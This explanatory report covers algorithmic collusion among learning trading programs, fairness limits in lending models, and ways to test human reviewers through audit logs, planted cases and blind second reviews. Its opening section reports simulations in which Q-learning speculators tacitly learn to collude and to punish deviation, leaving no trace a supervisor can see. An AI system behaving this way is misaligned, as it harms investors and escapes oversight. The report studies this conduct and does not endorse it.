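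Each speculator used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The program estimates how much each action earns in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the estimate after seeing the result. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Yet in a wide range of market conditions, they learned to earn more than they would have by competing with each other. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

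Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this happened. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned to punish cheating. In the invented example, a final price of $107.50 instead of $106 would show that someone had bought too much. Both programs would then buy 4,000 shares for a while, which would cost each $2,000 a round compared with holding back. Cheating would have gained only $2,250, so two rounds of punishment would be enough to make it unprofitable.

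With a lot of random trading, a price of $107.50 might be due to chance, so punishment doesn't work. The programs still kept their orders small because of a flaw in how they learned. If random trades move the price by $3, the profit on 4,000 shares changes by $12,000, but the profit on 3,000 shares changes by $9,000. Large orders therefore produce the worst results when luck is bad. After a few such results, the program's estimate of the profit from large orders drops and it stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the program keeps placing large orders until their average result becomes clear.

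The researchers call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second is more worrying for a supervisor because the trading records show no threat or punishment, only programs that each appear cautious. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, points out that a market of naive traders can produce good results if their errors are independent. The errors are not independent when the programs all learn the same mistaken caution.

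#### How far the simulations apply

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, which shows that such behaviour is possible but not that it is happening in real markets. All their simulated speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings and could react only to the previous period's values and prices. Real trading firms use different and mostly more complex systems, though some may rely on similar underlying models. Dou and colleagues were still revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

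A firm with a better algorithm could exploit rivals that hold back out of mistaken caution. Dou and colleagues reply that firms would avoid starting a race to build better algorithms, because it would end with low profits for everyone. That seems optimistic, since the first firm to upgrade would gain until the others caught up, and trading firms have competed on technology for decades.

Research on algorithms that price ordinary products gives mixed support. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, found that results depended heavily on the learning method and on how finely the programs could set prices. Finer price steps reduced the extra profit from collusion in some studies. One study found that a more advanced version of Q-learning did not collude, while another found that it learned to collude faster but earned less from doing so.

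Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two competing sellers with a newer learning method. The sellers could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of the simulations they learned punishments that made a brief price cut unprofitable. How long 50,000 periods takes depends on the market. An algorithm that learned from one result a second would need about two trading days, while one that learned from one result a day would need nearly 200 years.

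In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, financial columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection matters for punishment, since competition law has traditionally looked for an agreement or communication between firms. It matters less to the investor who sold at $106 instead of $108, because the loss is the same either way.

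Testing before release would probably miss the problem as well. A firm can run its algorithm on past prices to see how the algorithm would have traded, but those prices do not respond to its trades. The behaviour in these simulations appeared only when several programs learned from one another. A supervisor at either fund in the example sees only that fund's orders for 3,000 shares. An exchange or regulator could see both funds' orders, but would still have to work out that competing funds would have bought 4,000.

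## How can legal and fairness limits be built into a profit-seeking model?

A trading system with a cap on order size still pursues profit, but only through orders that fit under the cap. Lenders and insurers can restrict their models in the same way, with limits on unfairness, unaffordable lending or the number of cases that staff can review. A model that maximises its objective function subject to stated limits has a constrained objective. The loan figures below are invented unless a source is given.

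### Writing the limits down

Suppose a lender must decide on a batch of applications. For applicant *i*, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses, and let *vᵢ* be the expected profit on the loan. Let *rᵢ* be 1 if a person reviews the case, and *wᵢ* the profit that the lender expects the review to add. The lender then chooses every *aᵢ* and *rᵢ* to

maximise Σ(aᵢvᵢ + rᵢwᵢ)

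subject to limits such as these:

- the share of creditworthy applicants whom it refuses differs by at most 5 percentage points between groups A and B
- no approved borrower's repayments exceed 30% of her income
- the average interest rates of equally risky borrowers in the two groups differ by at most 1 point
- Σrᵢ is at most 100, because the staff can review only 100 cases

Software can apply the affordability limit to each applicant separately. The limit on wrongful refusals is much harder to apply, because it concerns averages and because the lender can only estimate which refused applicants would have repaid. A limit on approval rates requires no such estimate, since the lender can count approvals, but it ignores real differences in how likely people are to repay.

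### What a limit costs

A limit's shadow price is the profit the firm gives up for each unit the limit is tightened. If the firm would have satisfied the limit anyway, the shadow price is zero. For example, a rule that blocks orders above $4 billion costs a trading desk nothing if it never places an order above $1 billion.

In lending, the shadow price usually starts low and then rises. For example, the earlier lender has a margin of £300, a loss of £2,700 and a cut-off of 10%. To refuse fewer creditworthy people in group B, it approves group B applicants above the cut-off, starting with the least risky.

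| Predicted risk | Expected loss on 100 loans | Borrowers who repay | Cost per creditworthy borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | £3,000 | 89 | £34 |
| 15% | £15,000 | 85 | £176 |
| 20% | £30,000 | 80 | £375 |

The first few approvals cost almost nothing because a loan right at the cut-off breaks even. Insurance pricing is similar. In *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026), a mathematical analysis, a fairness limit costs nothing when prices already meet it and costs the most when it is strictest.

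The lender can also close the gap by refusing more creditworthy people in group A. Turning away 100 group A applicants at a predicted risk of 9% costs it £3,000 in profit and adds 91 wrongful refusals, or about £33 each. Approving people at 11% costs about the same, so a lender that cares only about profit would probably do some of both. A limit on the gap permits this even though the extra refusals help nobody in group B, while a cap on each group's own rate of wrongful refusals would not permit it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a related finding that requiring equal outcomes can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group, because the firm has less reason to invest in an accurate model.

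### Sharing out 100 reviews

Suppose the lender has refused several hundred people and can review 100 of the refusals. Applicants in group A have long credit histories and those in group B have short ones, so group B applicants find it harder to borrow elsewhere and lose more from a wrongful refusal. On average, reviewing a group A refusal is worth £90 to the lender and £100 to the applicant. In group B, it is worth £10 to the lender and £300 to the applicant.

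| Reviews for A and B | Value to the lender | Value to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| 50 and 50 | £5,000 | £20,000 |

A lender that maximises profit gives all 100 reviews to group A. Reserving 50 of them for group B lowers its profit by £4,000, or £80 for each review moved, while applicants gain £10,000. The shadow price, which is the profit lost by reserving one more review for group B, stays at £80 however many are reserved, because every review within a group is worth the same.

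These values leave out the reviewers' wages. If a careful review costs £25, as before, the lender loses £15 on each one for group B and would rather leave the reserved places empty. The rule must therefore require the reviews and also cover their quality. A rushed review that costs £5 and finds a third of the mistakes loses the lender less than £2, but is worth only £100 to the applicant. If the lender rushes all 50 group B reviews, applicants as a whole gain £10,000, the same as when group A got all the reviews.

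### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit rules out any model that breaks it. A developer can instead subtract a penalty from the objective, so that the model maximises profit minus, say, £50,000 for each percentage point of the gap. If each extra point earns the lender £60,000, the penalty is too small to remove the gap.

Raising the penalty does not always produce the result the developer wanted. If the objective includes a bonus for every group B review, the lender sends all 100 reviews to group A when the bonus is £79 and all 100 to group B when it is £81. No bonus makes it prefer 50 of each. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for hard limits in machine learning, proves that some problems are like this, with every fixed penalty leading the model either to break the limit or to overshoot it at a needless loss in performance. A penalty on any shortfall below 50 would work here, but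 only if it exceeded £80, so whoever sets it has to know the shadow price.

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, compared a hard limit with penalties on data about small-business loans. They required a model's average scores to be nearly equal for rural and other firms, and for new and established ones. Their hard limit replaces the model's scores with the closest set that meets this requirement. It does this during training, so the model learns to predict accurately while staying within the limit. The model met the requirement in all 25 repetitions of the experiment. A very heavy penalty also kept the model within the limit, but only by making it give every firm the same prediction, which is useless to a lender. With moderate penalties, models broke the limit 11 times in one set of tests on artificial data,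 and in four of those cases the gap was more than 15 times the target.

A lender that decides applications one at a time has no batch of scores to average. For such lenders, Troxell and colleagues use a penalty that rises when recent decisions have exceeded the permitted gap and falls when they have stayed below it. In the long run, the average gap meets the target. But an applicant's score then depends partly on who applied before her, so two identical applicants could get different scores on different days, and a reviewer would struggle to explain this to the one who was refused.

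### Choosing which cases to refer

The lender also needs a rule for picking the 100 cases. It could refer those about which the model is most uncertain. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is highest when the predicted risk is 50%. That works for a model that refuses people above 50%, but a lender with a cut-off of 10% would mostly send its reviewers people whose predicted risk is far above its cut-off. It would do better to consider how much the estimate could change. A predicted risk of 12% might be based on 20,000 similar borrowers or on 20, and a reviewer who gathers more facts is more likely to change the answer in the second case.

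If a lender refers the applications that score closest to the cut-off, human reviewers see the cases where review earns the lender the most. But they don't see the applicant whose corrupted file gives her a score of 30%, because that is too far from the cut-off.

A lender could also rank cases by expected harm, which is the chance that a refusal is wrong multiplied by what the applicant would lose. A refusal with a 5% chance of being wrong and a loss of £2,000 has an expected harm of £100, so it would rank above one with a 30% chance and a loss of £200, which has an expected harm of £60. But lenders have little commercial reason to find out what refused applicants lose.

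Methods known as learning to defer estimate whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right about each case. Suppose the model errs on 10% of applicants with unusual incomes and the reviewer on 4%, while on applicants with ordinary salaries the model errs on 3% and the reviewer on 6%. The software then refers only applicants with unusual incomes to the reviewer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, also assign different costs to different errors and limit each reviewer's workload. They tested their method on fraud detection with teams of nine simulated analysts, so it is not yet clear how well it predicts real analysts' mistakes.

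*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes account of queues. Referring one more case to a busy reviewer delays every case behind it, so the total delay a referral causes depends on how many cases are waiting. A rule that weighs this delay might give an applicant a human review on a quiet Monday but not on a busy Friday.

Learning to defer also needs examples of reviewers' decisions, which cost money to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that developers can train these systems well with far fewer examples. For refused loans, the shortage of correct answers to compare those decisions with is more serious. The method minimises whatever costs the developer enters, so if these are the lender's costs alone, it will send all 100 reviews to group A.

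The number of reviewers can matter more than any of these rules. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a formula that sets a single risk threshold for intervening in a case. The formula weighs missed cases, needless interventions and differences between groups, subject to a cap on the total number of interventions. In over 80% of the combinations tested, the cap alone determined the threshold. This is partly because the method uses one threshold for everybody, so the weights have no effect once more cases qualify than the staff can handle. Even so, if a lender has few reviewers, its staffing budget may matter more than its fairness formula.

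Singh and colleagues argue that separate thresholds for protected groups would break American credit law, so they use a single one. Reserving reviews for group B might meet the same objection if it were a racial group instead of people with short credit histories, although a review does not lower the threshold.

### Measured costs in credit and insurance

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, estimated the cost of fairness on seven sets of real credit data, the largest covering 307,511 applicants. They compared an unconstrained model with eight methods for treating applicants under 25 more fairly. With the best of these methods, a lender could reduce the gap in error rates to below 20 percentage points at an average cost of 4.9% of its profit. Eliminating the gap cost more than 35% of profit. As in the earlier example, the shadow price rose as the fairness limit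 tightened.

The 4.9% is probably optimistic. Kozodoi and colleagues picked the best results from the same test data on which they measured the cost, but a lender has to choose a method before knowing how well it will work. A poor choice is expensive. Profit fell by an average of 22% across all eight methods, and three of them reduced profit while widening the gap in error rates.

A gap of 20 points is also large. The measure averages the gap in wrongful refusals and the gap in wrongful approvals, so a lender could refuse 15% of creditworthy older applicants and 35% of creditworthy young ones and still pass if the gap in wrongful approvals was a little smaller.

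The evidence from motor insurance is mixed. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) found on two real datasets that fairer models were less accurate and that different kinds of fairness conflicted. One model treated groups more equally but did worse on a counterfactual test, which asks whether a customer's price would change if only the protected characteristic did. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) reported a more encouraging result on Belgian data. With some adjustments to make premiums more realistic, a pricing policy that was much fairer between men and women had an estimated value close to that of the most profitable one.

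*Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a fairness limit can raise profit when a firm misjudges how customers respond to prices and the limit happens to make its estimates more accurate. If the firm's estimates are already accurate, it earns less profit by imposing the limit during estimation than by imposing it later, when it sets prices.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

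Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Some of these models treat groups more equally than others, so a lender may be able to reduce a gap in approvals without losing accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases and that firms should make a reasonable effort to find them.

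In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) used a simple search to look for less discriminatory models. They trained thousands of versions of a model on random samples of the same data, drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. On a dataset about who earns over $50,000 a year, a model that combines many decision trees reduced the gap by about one percentage point and became slightly more useful to the firm. A single decision tree reduced the gap by 4.5 points with no clear loss of usefulness, while a simpler statistical model reduced it but lost some usefulness. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

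The search takes few resources, but in this test it brought modest benefits overall and none on the only credit dataset. Equally accurate models can also earn different profits, because a lender loses different amounts on wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

A refused borrower who wants to prove that a better model existed could always produce one that fits past data perfectly by memorising who repaid, but it would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory model by how it can reasonably be expected to perform in future, which leaves courts to judge what is reasonable. They also warn against punishing a firm just because it tested and rejected a model that later proved fairer. In their experiments, an honest search often passed over the model that later had the smallest gap between groups.

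American lenders have recently lost much of their legal reason to search for models with less unequal effects. Until 2026, Regulation B recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral policy has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, removed these claims in a rule published on 22 April, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Neutral criteria now violate Regulation B only if a lender designs or applies them as deliberate stand-ins for a protected characteristic.

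The change took effect on 21 July. It leaves state laws and the Fair Housing Act alone, so mortgage lenders can still face such claims (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*). It mainly affects credit cards, car loans and unsecured loans. Two civil rights and community groups sued on 29 October to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them.

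### Who waits when the model is unsure

Referring uncertain cases to a person can affect some groups more than others, even when it is meant as a safeguard. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that withhold an uncertain prediction and leave the loan officer to decide without it. Models tend to be less certain about groups that appear less often in past lending data. If a lender's model is unsure about 10% of one group and 30% of another, then out of 1,000 applicants from each, 100 in the first group and 300 in the second wait for a manual decision. The second group's results also depend more on which officer handles the file.

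Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding predictions could fail this test. The lender would have to show that unaided officers make fewer mistakes in these cases, and that no less harmful measure would achieve the same aim. The lender could instead correct the model's estimates for the affected group or set a different uncertainty threshold for each group, though Singh and colleagues consider the latter kind of measure unlawful in American lending.

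Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the officer loses no information. They worry most that an officer will treat the flag as a mark against the applicant and refuse someone the model would have approved. They cite research in which most overrides were no better than chance or favoured people who already had an advantage. Their own analysis uses a hypothetical lender, so it can't show how real officers would respond to a flag.

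Whether referral burdens an applicant depends on what would have happened without it. An applicant at 12% would otherwise be refused automatically, so a few days' wait gives her a chance of a loan. An applicant at 9% would otherwise get the money the same afternoon, so referral brings only delay and the risk of a refusal. A lender could protect the second applicant by referring only uncertain refusals, but it would lose the profit from catching bad approvals. In Britain, an applicant whom an officer refuses after a proper review also loses the Article 22C right to another review.

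### Harms that no limit covers

A limit applies only to what someone has defined and measured, and that measure may not capture the harm. Suppose a lender must give two groups the same average risk score. Everyone in group A scores 9%, while half of group B scores 2% and the other half 16%. Both groups average 9%, so the lender meets the limit. But if it approves only applicants who score below 10%, it approves all of group A and half of group B.

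Kozodoi and colleagues' measure of error rates combines the differences between groups in wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals so that they can cancel out. If a model's rate of wrongly refusing creditworthy applicants is 20 percentage points higher for young people than for older people, and its rate of wrongly approving applicants who will default is also 20 points higher for young people, the measure is zero. The model would be rated perfectly fair even though it is worse at judging young applicants.

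The calculation leaves out other harms. No limit covered what the sellers lost when the two trading funds held back their orders. Group limits also don't catch mistakes that affect both groups equally. If a credit agency mixes up files equally often in groups A and B, the gap between them is zero, and the lender keeps refusing people in both groups because of someone else's debts.

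## How can override rights, audit logs and tests make review work?

A careful reviewer can catch a mixed-up credit file, which limits on differences between groups won't detect. But applicants and regulators can't watch her work, so the lender needs evidence that she would catch one. The process proposed below could produce that evidence, though some parts of it are better supported than others. The loan figures in this section are invented.

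1. Software sends a refusal to a randomly chosen reviewer who has no sales target.
2. The reviewer reads the file and looks for something the model did not have, for example by phoning the applicant.
3. She upholds or reverses the refusal and gives a reason either way.
4. If she wants to override the model in the lender's favour, a second person must agree before the decision takes effect.
5. The system saves what she saw and did in an audit log.
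6. The lender plants errors in her queue, has colleagues repeat some of her reviews without seeing her answers, and lends to a few refused applicants at random.
7. If she misses too many errors, the lender retrains her and has someone else redo her recent cases.

### Who may change what

A lender could divide authority over its loans like this:

| Change | Who may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
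| Correct a fact and rerun the model | Any reviewer | She attaches proof, and the log keeps every run |
| Approve someone the model refused | Any reviewer, up to a set loan size and risk | A senior reviewer decides above those limits |
| Refuse someone the model approved, or charge more | Two reviewers together | Both agree before the applicant hears |
| Move the cut-off | The managers who set policy | Reviewers report cases that suggest it is wrong |

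Berg and colleagues found loan officers using factual corrections, which may look harmless, to push applications past a cut-off. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* requires some banks to document overrides of risk grades, including changes to a model's inputs as well as its outputs.

Reviewers who can approve people the model refused could help an applicant who missed a payment because she was in hospital, but only if her score is within the limits on that power. If the model refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%, and reviewers may approve nobody above 8.5%, they can't approve her at 9%.

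The best evidence that a second opinion helps comes from mortgages. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied 75,000 applications at a large European bank whose loan officers had an incentive to lend as much as possible. If an applicant's data looked risky enough, a risk manager also had to approve the loan. The bank used a sharp threshold for this rule and moved it during the study, so Berg could compare similar loans with and without a risk manager. Involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half.

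The risk managers' advantage came from their incentives. In a 2014 talk on the study, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal to make someone a saint. The devil's advocate knows no more than anyone else and rarely defeats a candidate, but his presence keeps the supporters honest. A second reviewer who almost never says no may still be useful in the same way.

Those risk managers protected the bank from bad loans. A refused applicant needs a second reviewer with the opposite incentive, one the lender judges by how many good borrowers she keeps from being refused. Berg did not test such a role, and a lender has little commercial reason to create one for refusals that cost it nothing.

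### Protection from targets

Formal authority is of little use to reviewers whose employer rewards something other than careful review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed the notices without proper review.

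According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance that predates the 2025 Act, reviewers must be confident that their employer will not penalise them for overriding a model. The ICO adds that policies and training cannot create this confidence without a supportive culture. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit, also recommends manageable caseloads and independent reviewers. These are recommendations, but Berg's mortgage results and the studies of loan officers' bonuses suggest that incentives change decisions.

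Reviewers should also have to give reasons when they agree with the model, so that agreeing is not the quicker choice. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 167 hours, and a two-minute explanation for every case would add about 33 hours. In its earlier guidance, the ICO asks for meaningful explanations "for either rejecting or accepting" a system's output.

### When agreement becomes automation

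In that guidance, the ICO warns that if a lender's reviewers routinely agree with the model and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, their decisions may effectively be solely automated. The warning dates from a 2019 blog post by Binns and Gallo, *Automated Decision Making*, according to a summary on Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog. It also fits the current British test, so a lender that ignores it may owe refused applicants reviews under Article 22C.

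Frequent agreement is not enough to trigger the warning. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Union paper cites this as a reason to ask whether officers exercised their own judgement. But Ben, the best of the three hypothetical reviewers, upheld 94% of refusals. A lender can defend such a rate if it can show what its reviewers did in the cases where they agreed with the system.

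It also helps if reviewers have information the model lacks. The ICO reasoned that reviewers who can use only the model's own data are arguably not considering any additional factors, so their review may not be meaningful. It suggested that reviewers could speak to the person concerned. This matches the lending studies, in which people did best when they had information that the model didn't.

### What an audit log should record

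An audit log should let an outsider reconstruct the review. The entry below concerns a man who applied for £5,000 over three years.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Credit model 4.2, cut-off 8% |
| Inputs | All 214 items as the model received them, including monthly income of £2,100 |
| Recommendation | Refuse. Predicted risk 11%, mainly because of high card balances and a short time in his job |
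| Reviewer | Reviewer 31, no sales target, may approve up to 20% risk |
| What she saw | Credit file, application form, bank statements, score and main reasons |
| Time spent | 19 minutes, including a six-minute call |
| New evidence | Two payslips showing that his overtime has ended and his income is now £1,650 |
| Reruns | One, with the new income. Predicted risk rose to 13% |
| Decision | Refusal upheld |
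| Reason | Debt repayments would take 36% of his income, above the 30% limit. At £2,100 they would have taken 28% |
| Later outcome | No loan made. A second reviewer, who did not see this decision, also refused |

The reviewer upheld the model's refusal, but for a reason that was not available to the model. A log entry that said only "refusal upheld, 19 minutes" would look much the same if she had taken a break instead of phoning him.

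A reviewer can fake parts of a log entry, for example by pasting the same reason into 400 cases or claiming a call she never made. The lender should therefore take times and events from other systems where it can, such as the phone company's call records and the document system's record of which pages she opened. It can also search for repeated wording. Even a complete log cannot show what she was thinking when she reviewed the file.

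#### What the AI Act requires

From December 2027, *Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum log contents, including the identity of the people who verify a result, only for certain biometric systems. A credit system's log could therefore comply without showing how long an officer looked at a file.

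Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, firms that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may override this rule. Banks and other financial institutions that already have governance duties under EU financial law must keep the logs with the records that law requires. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have matching duties.

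Six months of logs is not enough to check credit decisions. If a model predicts default within a year, a lender that deletes its logs after six months cannot compare a reviewer's reasons with what the borrower did. But the logs also contain payslips and notes of private conversations, so the lender should not keep everything indefinitely. It could delete those documents sooner and keep the decision, the reason and the outcome.

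A log also does not prove that the reviewer had any power. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article in the privacy trade press, warns firms against relying on an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what triggers her involvement and who she can escalate a case to.

#### Using the outcomes

For approved loans, a lender can use the log to check whether overrides were right on average. A bank described one such check in a question to the European Banking Authority. Suppose the model predicts that 12% of a group of borrowers will default, reviewers change this to 4%, and 7% default. The reviewers were right to lower the estimate, but they lowered it too far.

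European Banking Authority guidelines ask banks that calculate capital requirements with their own risk models to compare a model's performance before and after overrides, according to *Human Judgement* on the Open Risk Manual, a reference site. If overrides make the model's estimates significantly worse, the bank must correct how staff use overrides. If there are many overrides, the bank should improve the model.

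### Minimum times and override quotas

A regulator worried about thirty-second reviews might require at least five minutes per case. A minimum can rule out impossibly short reviews, but it can't ensure that reviewers spend the time on the case. A reviewer could open a file, answer her email and click "uphold" after five minutes. She could also open ten files at once and finish them all in five minutes, and the record would show at least five minutes for each. Auditors could look for overlapping review times and for an unusual number of reviews that end just after the minimum.

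An override quota would do more damage. Anna overrode the model in 39 of 1,000 cases (3.9%), so she would need 11 more reversals to meet a 5% quota. If she picked them at random from the refusals she had upheld, she would probably reverse at most one wrong refusal and ten or eleven correct ones. Her wrong decisions would rise from 49 to about 59, yet the lender could report more active oversight.

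These two examples are based on reasoning, not on findings from lenders that tried such rules. The closest evidence comes from Berg and colleagues' study, in which the officers changed applicants' data when they faced a sales target and a fixed cut-off. Review times and override rates are more useful if auditors use them to decide when to open a sample of files and do not reward reviewers for reaching a particular number.

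### Planting cases with known answers

A lender can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some. It copies the file of a past borrower who repaid, changes the identifying details, and adds another person's missed payments. The model refuses the altered application, which then goes into the reviewer's queue. The lender knows the reviewer should reverse the refusal, because the missed payments are not the applicant's. If the reviewer phones the applicant, a colleague plays that role.

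Suppose each reviewer gets ten planted wrong refusals a month, and Anna catches 40% of wrong refusals while Ben catches 80%. With a pass mark of seven, Anna would pass about one month in 18 and Ben would fail about one month in eight, so a few months of results would distinguish them fairly reliably. If a careful review costs £25, the ten cases cost £250 a month for each reviewer.

The lender should plant sound refusals as well, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by reversing everything. Measuring how often Anna and Ben wrongly reverse sound refusals takes much longer. At a rate of 2%, each would average one such mistake in 50 cases, so the lender would need several hundred cases per reviewer.

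Airports already test staff with planted cases. The European Union paper describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. The paper recommends the idea for keeping overseers alert. It also cites research on industrial control in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias. Lending is a different task, so this evidence supports trying planted cases but doesn't prove that they would improve loan decisions. The ICO toolkit lists a similar exercise, mystery shopping, but only as an option.

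A firm could test a trading desk the same way, by sending its monitoring staff a simulated alert and timing how long they take to stop the algorithm. A drill at Citigroup might have revealed that the covering desk was too busy to act on alerts. The firm has to keep such a test separate from live orders, as Knight Capital's accident with test data showed.

Planted cases are fairly easy to game. Reviewers may notice that fake applicants have oddly tidy files and may warn each other. A lender that wants good results can plant obvious mistakes, so an outside auditor should choose the cases. The results also apply only to the kind of error tested, so a reviewer who spots every mixed-up file may still misjudge an unusual income.

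Staff should know that the lender uses planted cases, but not which ones they are. The lender must never leave a known mistake in a real applicant's file to see whether anyone notices. It must also keep the fictional loans out of its accounts and its models' training data.

### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same case without knowing what the first one decided. The European Union paper calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" and says it encourages independent thinking. In the sequential form, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. The paper recommends blind review but offers no evidence that it works. Berg's study of risk managers is evidence that an additional approval can work, but it did not test blind review.

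Two reviewers can agree on most cases even if both are bad at reviewing. Suppose two people like Carla, who reverses refusals at random, each review the same 1,000 refusals. We can compare them with two people like Ben, assuming that the two people in each pair make their mistakes independently of each other.

| | Two reviewers like Carla | Two reviewers like Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they agree | 889 | 947 |
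| Refusals that both reverse | 3 or 4 | 32 |

The agreement rates are similar, at 89% and 95%. The number of refusals that both reverse is much more informative, because Ben's reversals depend on what is in the files, unlike Carla's. Two people who upheld every refusal would agree on all 1,000 cases, so a lender that reports only agreement would give them the best score even though they corrected no mistakes.

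The overlap between two reviewers' findings on the same cases can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose a third person checks all the refusals they reversed and finds that each reviewer caught 40 wrong refusals, 32 of them the same. The second reviewer therefore caught 32 of the first one's 40, or 80%. If he is equally good at finding other errors, his own 40 are also 80% of the total, which makes 50 wrong refusals. The two reviewers found 48 of these between them, so an estimated two were missed by both.

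This estimate will be too low if some errors are much harder to see than others, because both reviewers would find the same easy ones and miss the same hard ones. They might also share automation bias if both see the model's recommendation. The lender could hide the recommendation from the second reviewer, but loan officers who work without a model tend to make more mistakes of their own.

Blind reviews are expensive, and only about five in 100 refusals would be wrong. The European Union paper suggests checking more of the high-risk or uncertain decisions while still sampling different groups of people. It also warns that sampling after the decision leaves mistakes outside the sample uncorrected. When a second review finds a wrongful refusal, the lender should contact the applicant, who may by then have borrowed elsewhere.

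Colleagues can undermine the method by conferring, or by judging each other leniently because they will swap roles next week. Random pairing makes this harder. The ICO also notes that people lose some privacy when human reviewers consider extra personal data, and a second review shows another employee the same payslips. The lender's financial risk is small, because a second opinion takes only staff time until the lender acts on it.

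A health insurer would gain more from this method than a lender. A second doctor can judge from a refused claim and the patient's records whether the treatment was necessary, without waiting for a later outcome. But two loan officers can agree that an applicant looks risky and both be wrong about whether he would have repaid.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

The only direct way to learn whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. A lender could include applicants whose refusals its reviewers had upheld, which would test the reviewers as well as the model.

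The earlier applicants with a predicted risk of 12% were an even mix of 4% and 20% risks. If reviewers find all the 4% risks, the refusals they uphold will include only 20% risks, but if they sign everything without looking, the upheld refusals will still be an even mix. The lender approves 200 applicants at random from the upheld refusals and waits a year.

| | Expected defaults among 200 | Expected loss |
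|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found all the 4% risks | 40 | £60,000 |
| Reviewers looked at nothing | 24 | £12,000 |

The two results are far enough apart that chance would seldom make one look like the other. But lenders that trust their reviewers have the least reason to pay for the test. It costs five times as much when review works well, because the lender is then lending only to bad risks.

The lender can reduce the cost by approving fewer of the riskiest applicants. It might approve one in five people with a predicted 11% chance of default and count each of those borrowers five times, then approve one in 50 at 18% and count each of them 50 times. It can also cap loan sizes and its total loss. However, small loans may have different default rates from large ones, and a few borrowers who each count 50 times make the result less precise.

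Some of these borrowers will be worse off, which is an ethical problem. In the first case, 40 of the 200 default, which damages their credit records and may leave them with debts that a refusal would have spared them. The lender could promise not to pursue them for the debt, but borrowers who knew this would have less reason to repay, and the test would no longer measure ordinary risk. The lender should at least exclude anyone who can't afford the repayments, even though it will then learn nothing about mistakes in its affordability rule. It also treats people unequally by selecting at random, since one refused applicant gets a loan and another with the same file doesn't.

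The ICO toolkit's checks do not include random approvals. The South African lender and the online platform that approved every applicant showed that such tests are possible. But both made loans unlike a typical bank's, so neither shows that a bank's supervisor would accept the losses. Lenders should mark each random approval in the log as part of a test. Otherwise a default could count against the reviewer who had correctly refused the loan.

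Officers can also stop the sample from being random by ignoring the computer's choices, as they often did in South Africa. If they turn away the applicants who look worst, the rest will repay more often than refused applicants in general, and the lender will overestimate how many of its refusals were wrong. To prevent this, software should select the applicants and record the selection before an officer sees the file, and the lender should count everyone selected, including those who never got a loan.

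## Should regulators rely on human review?

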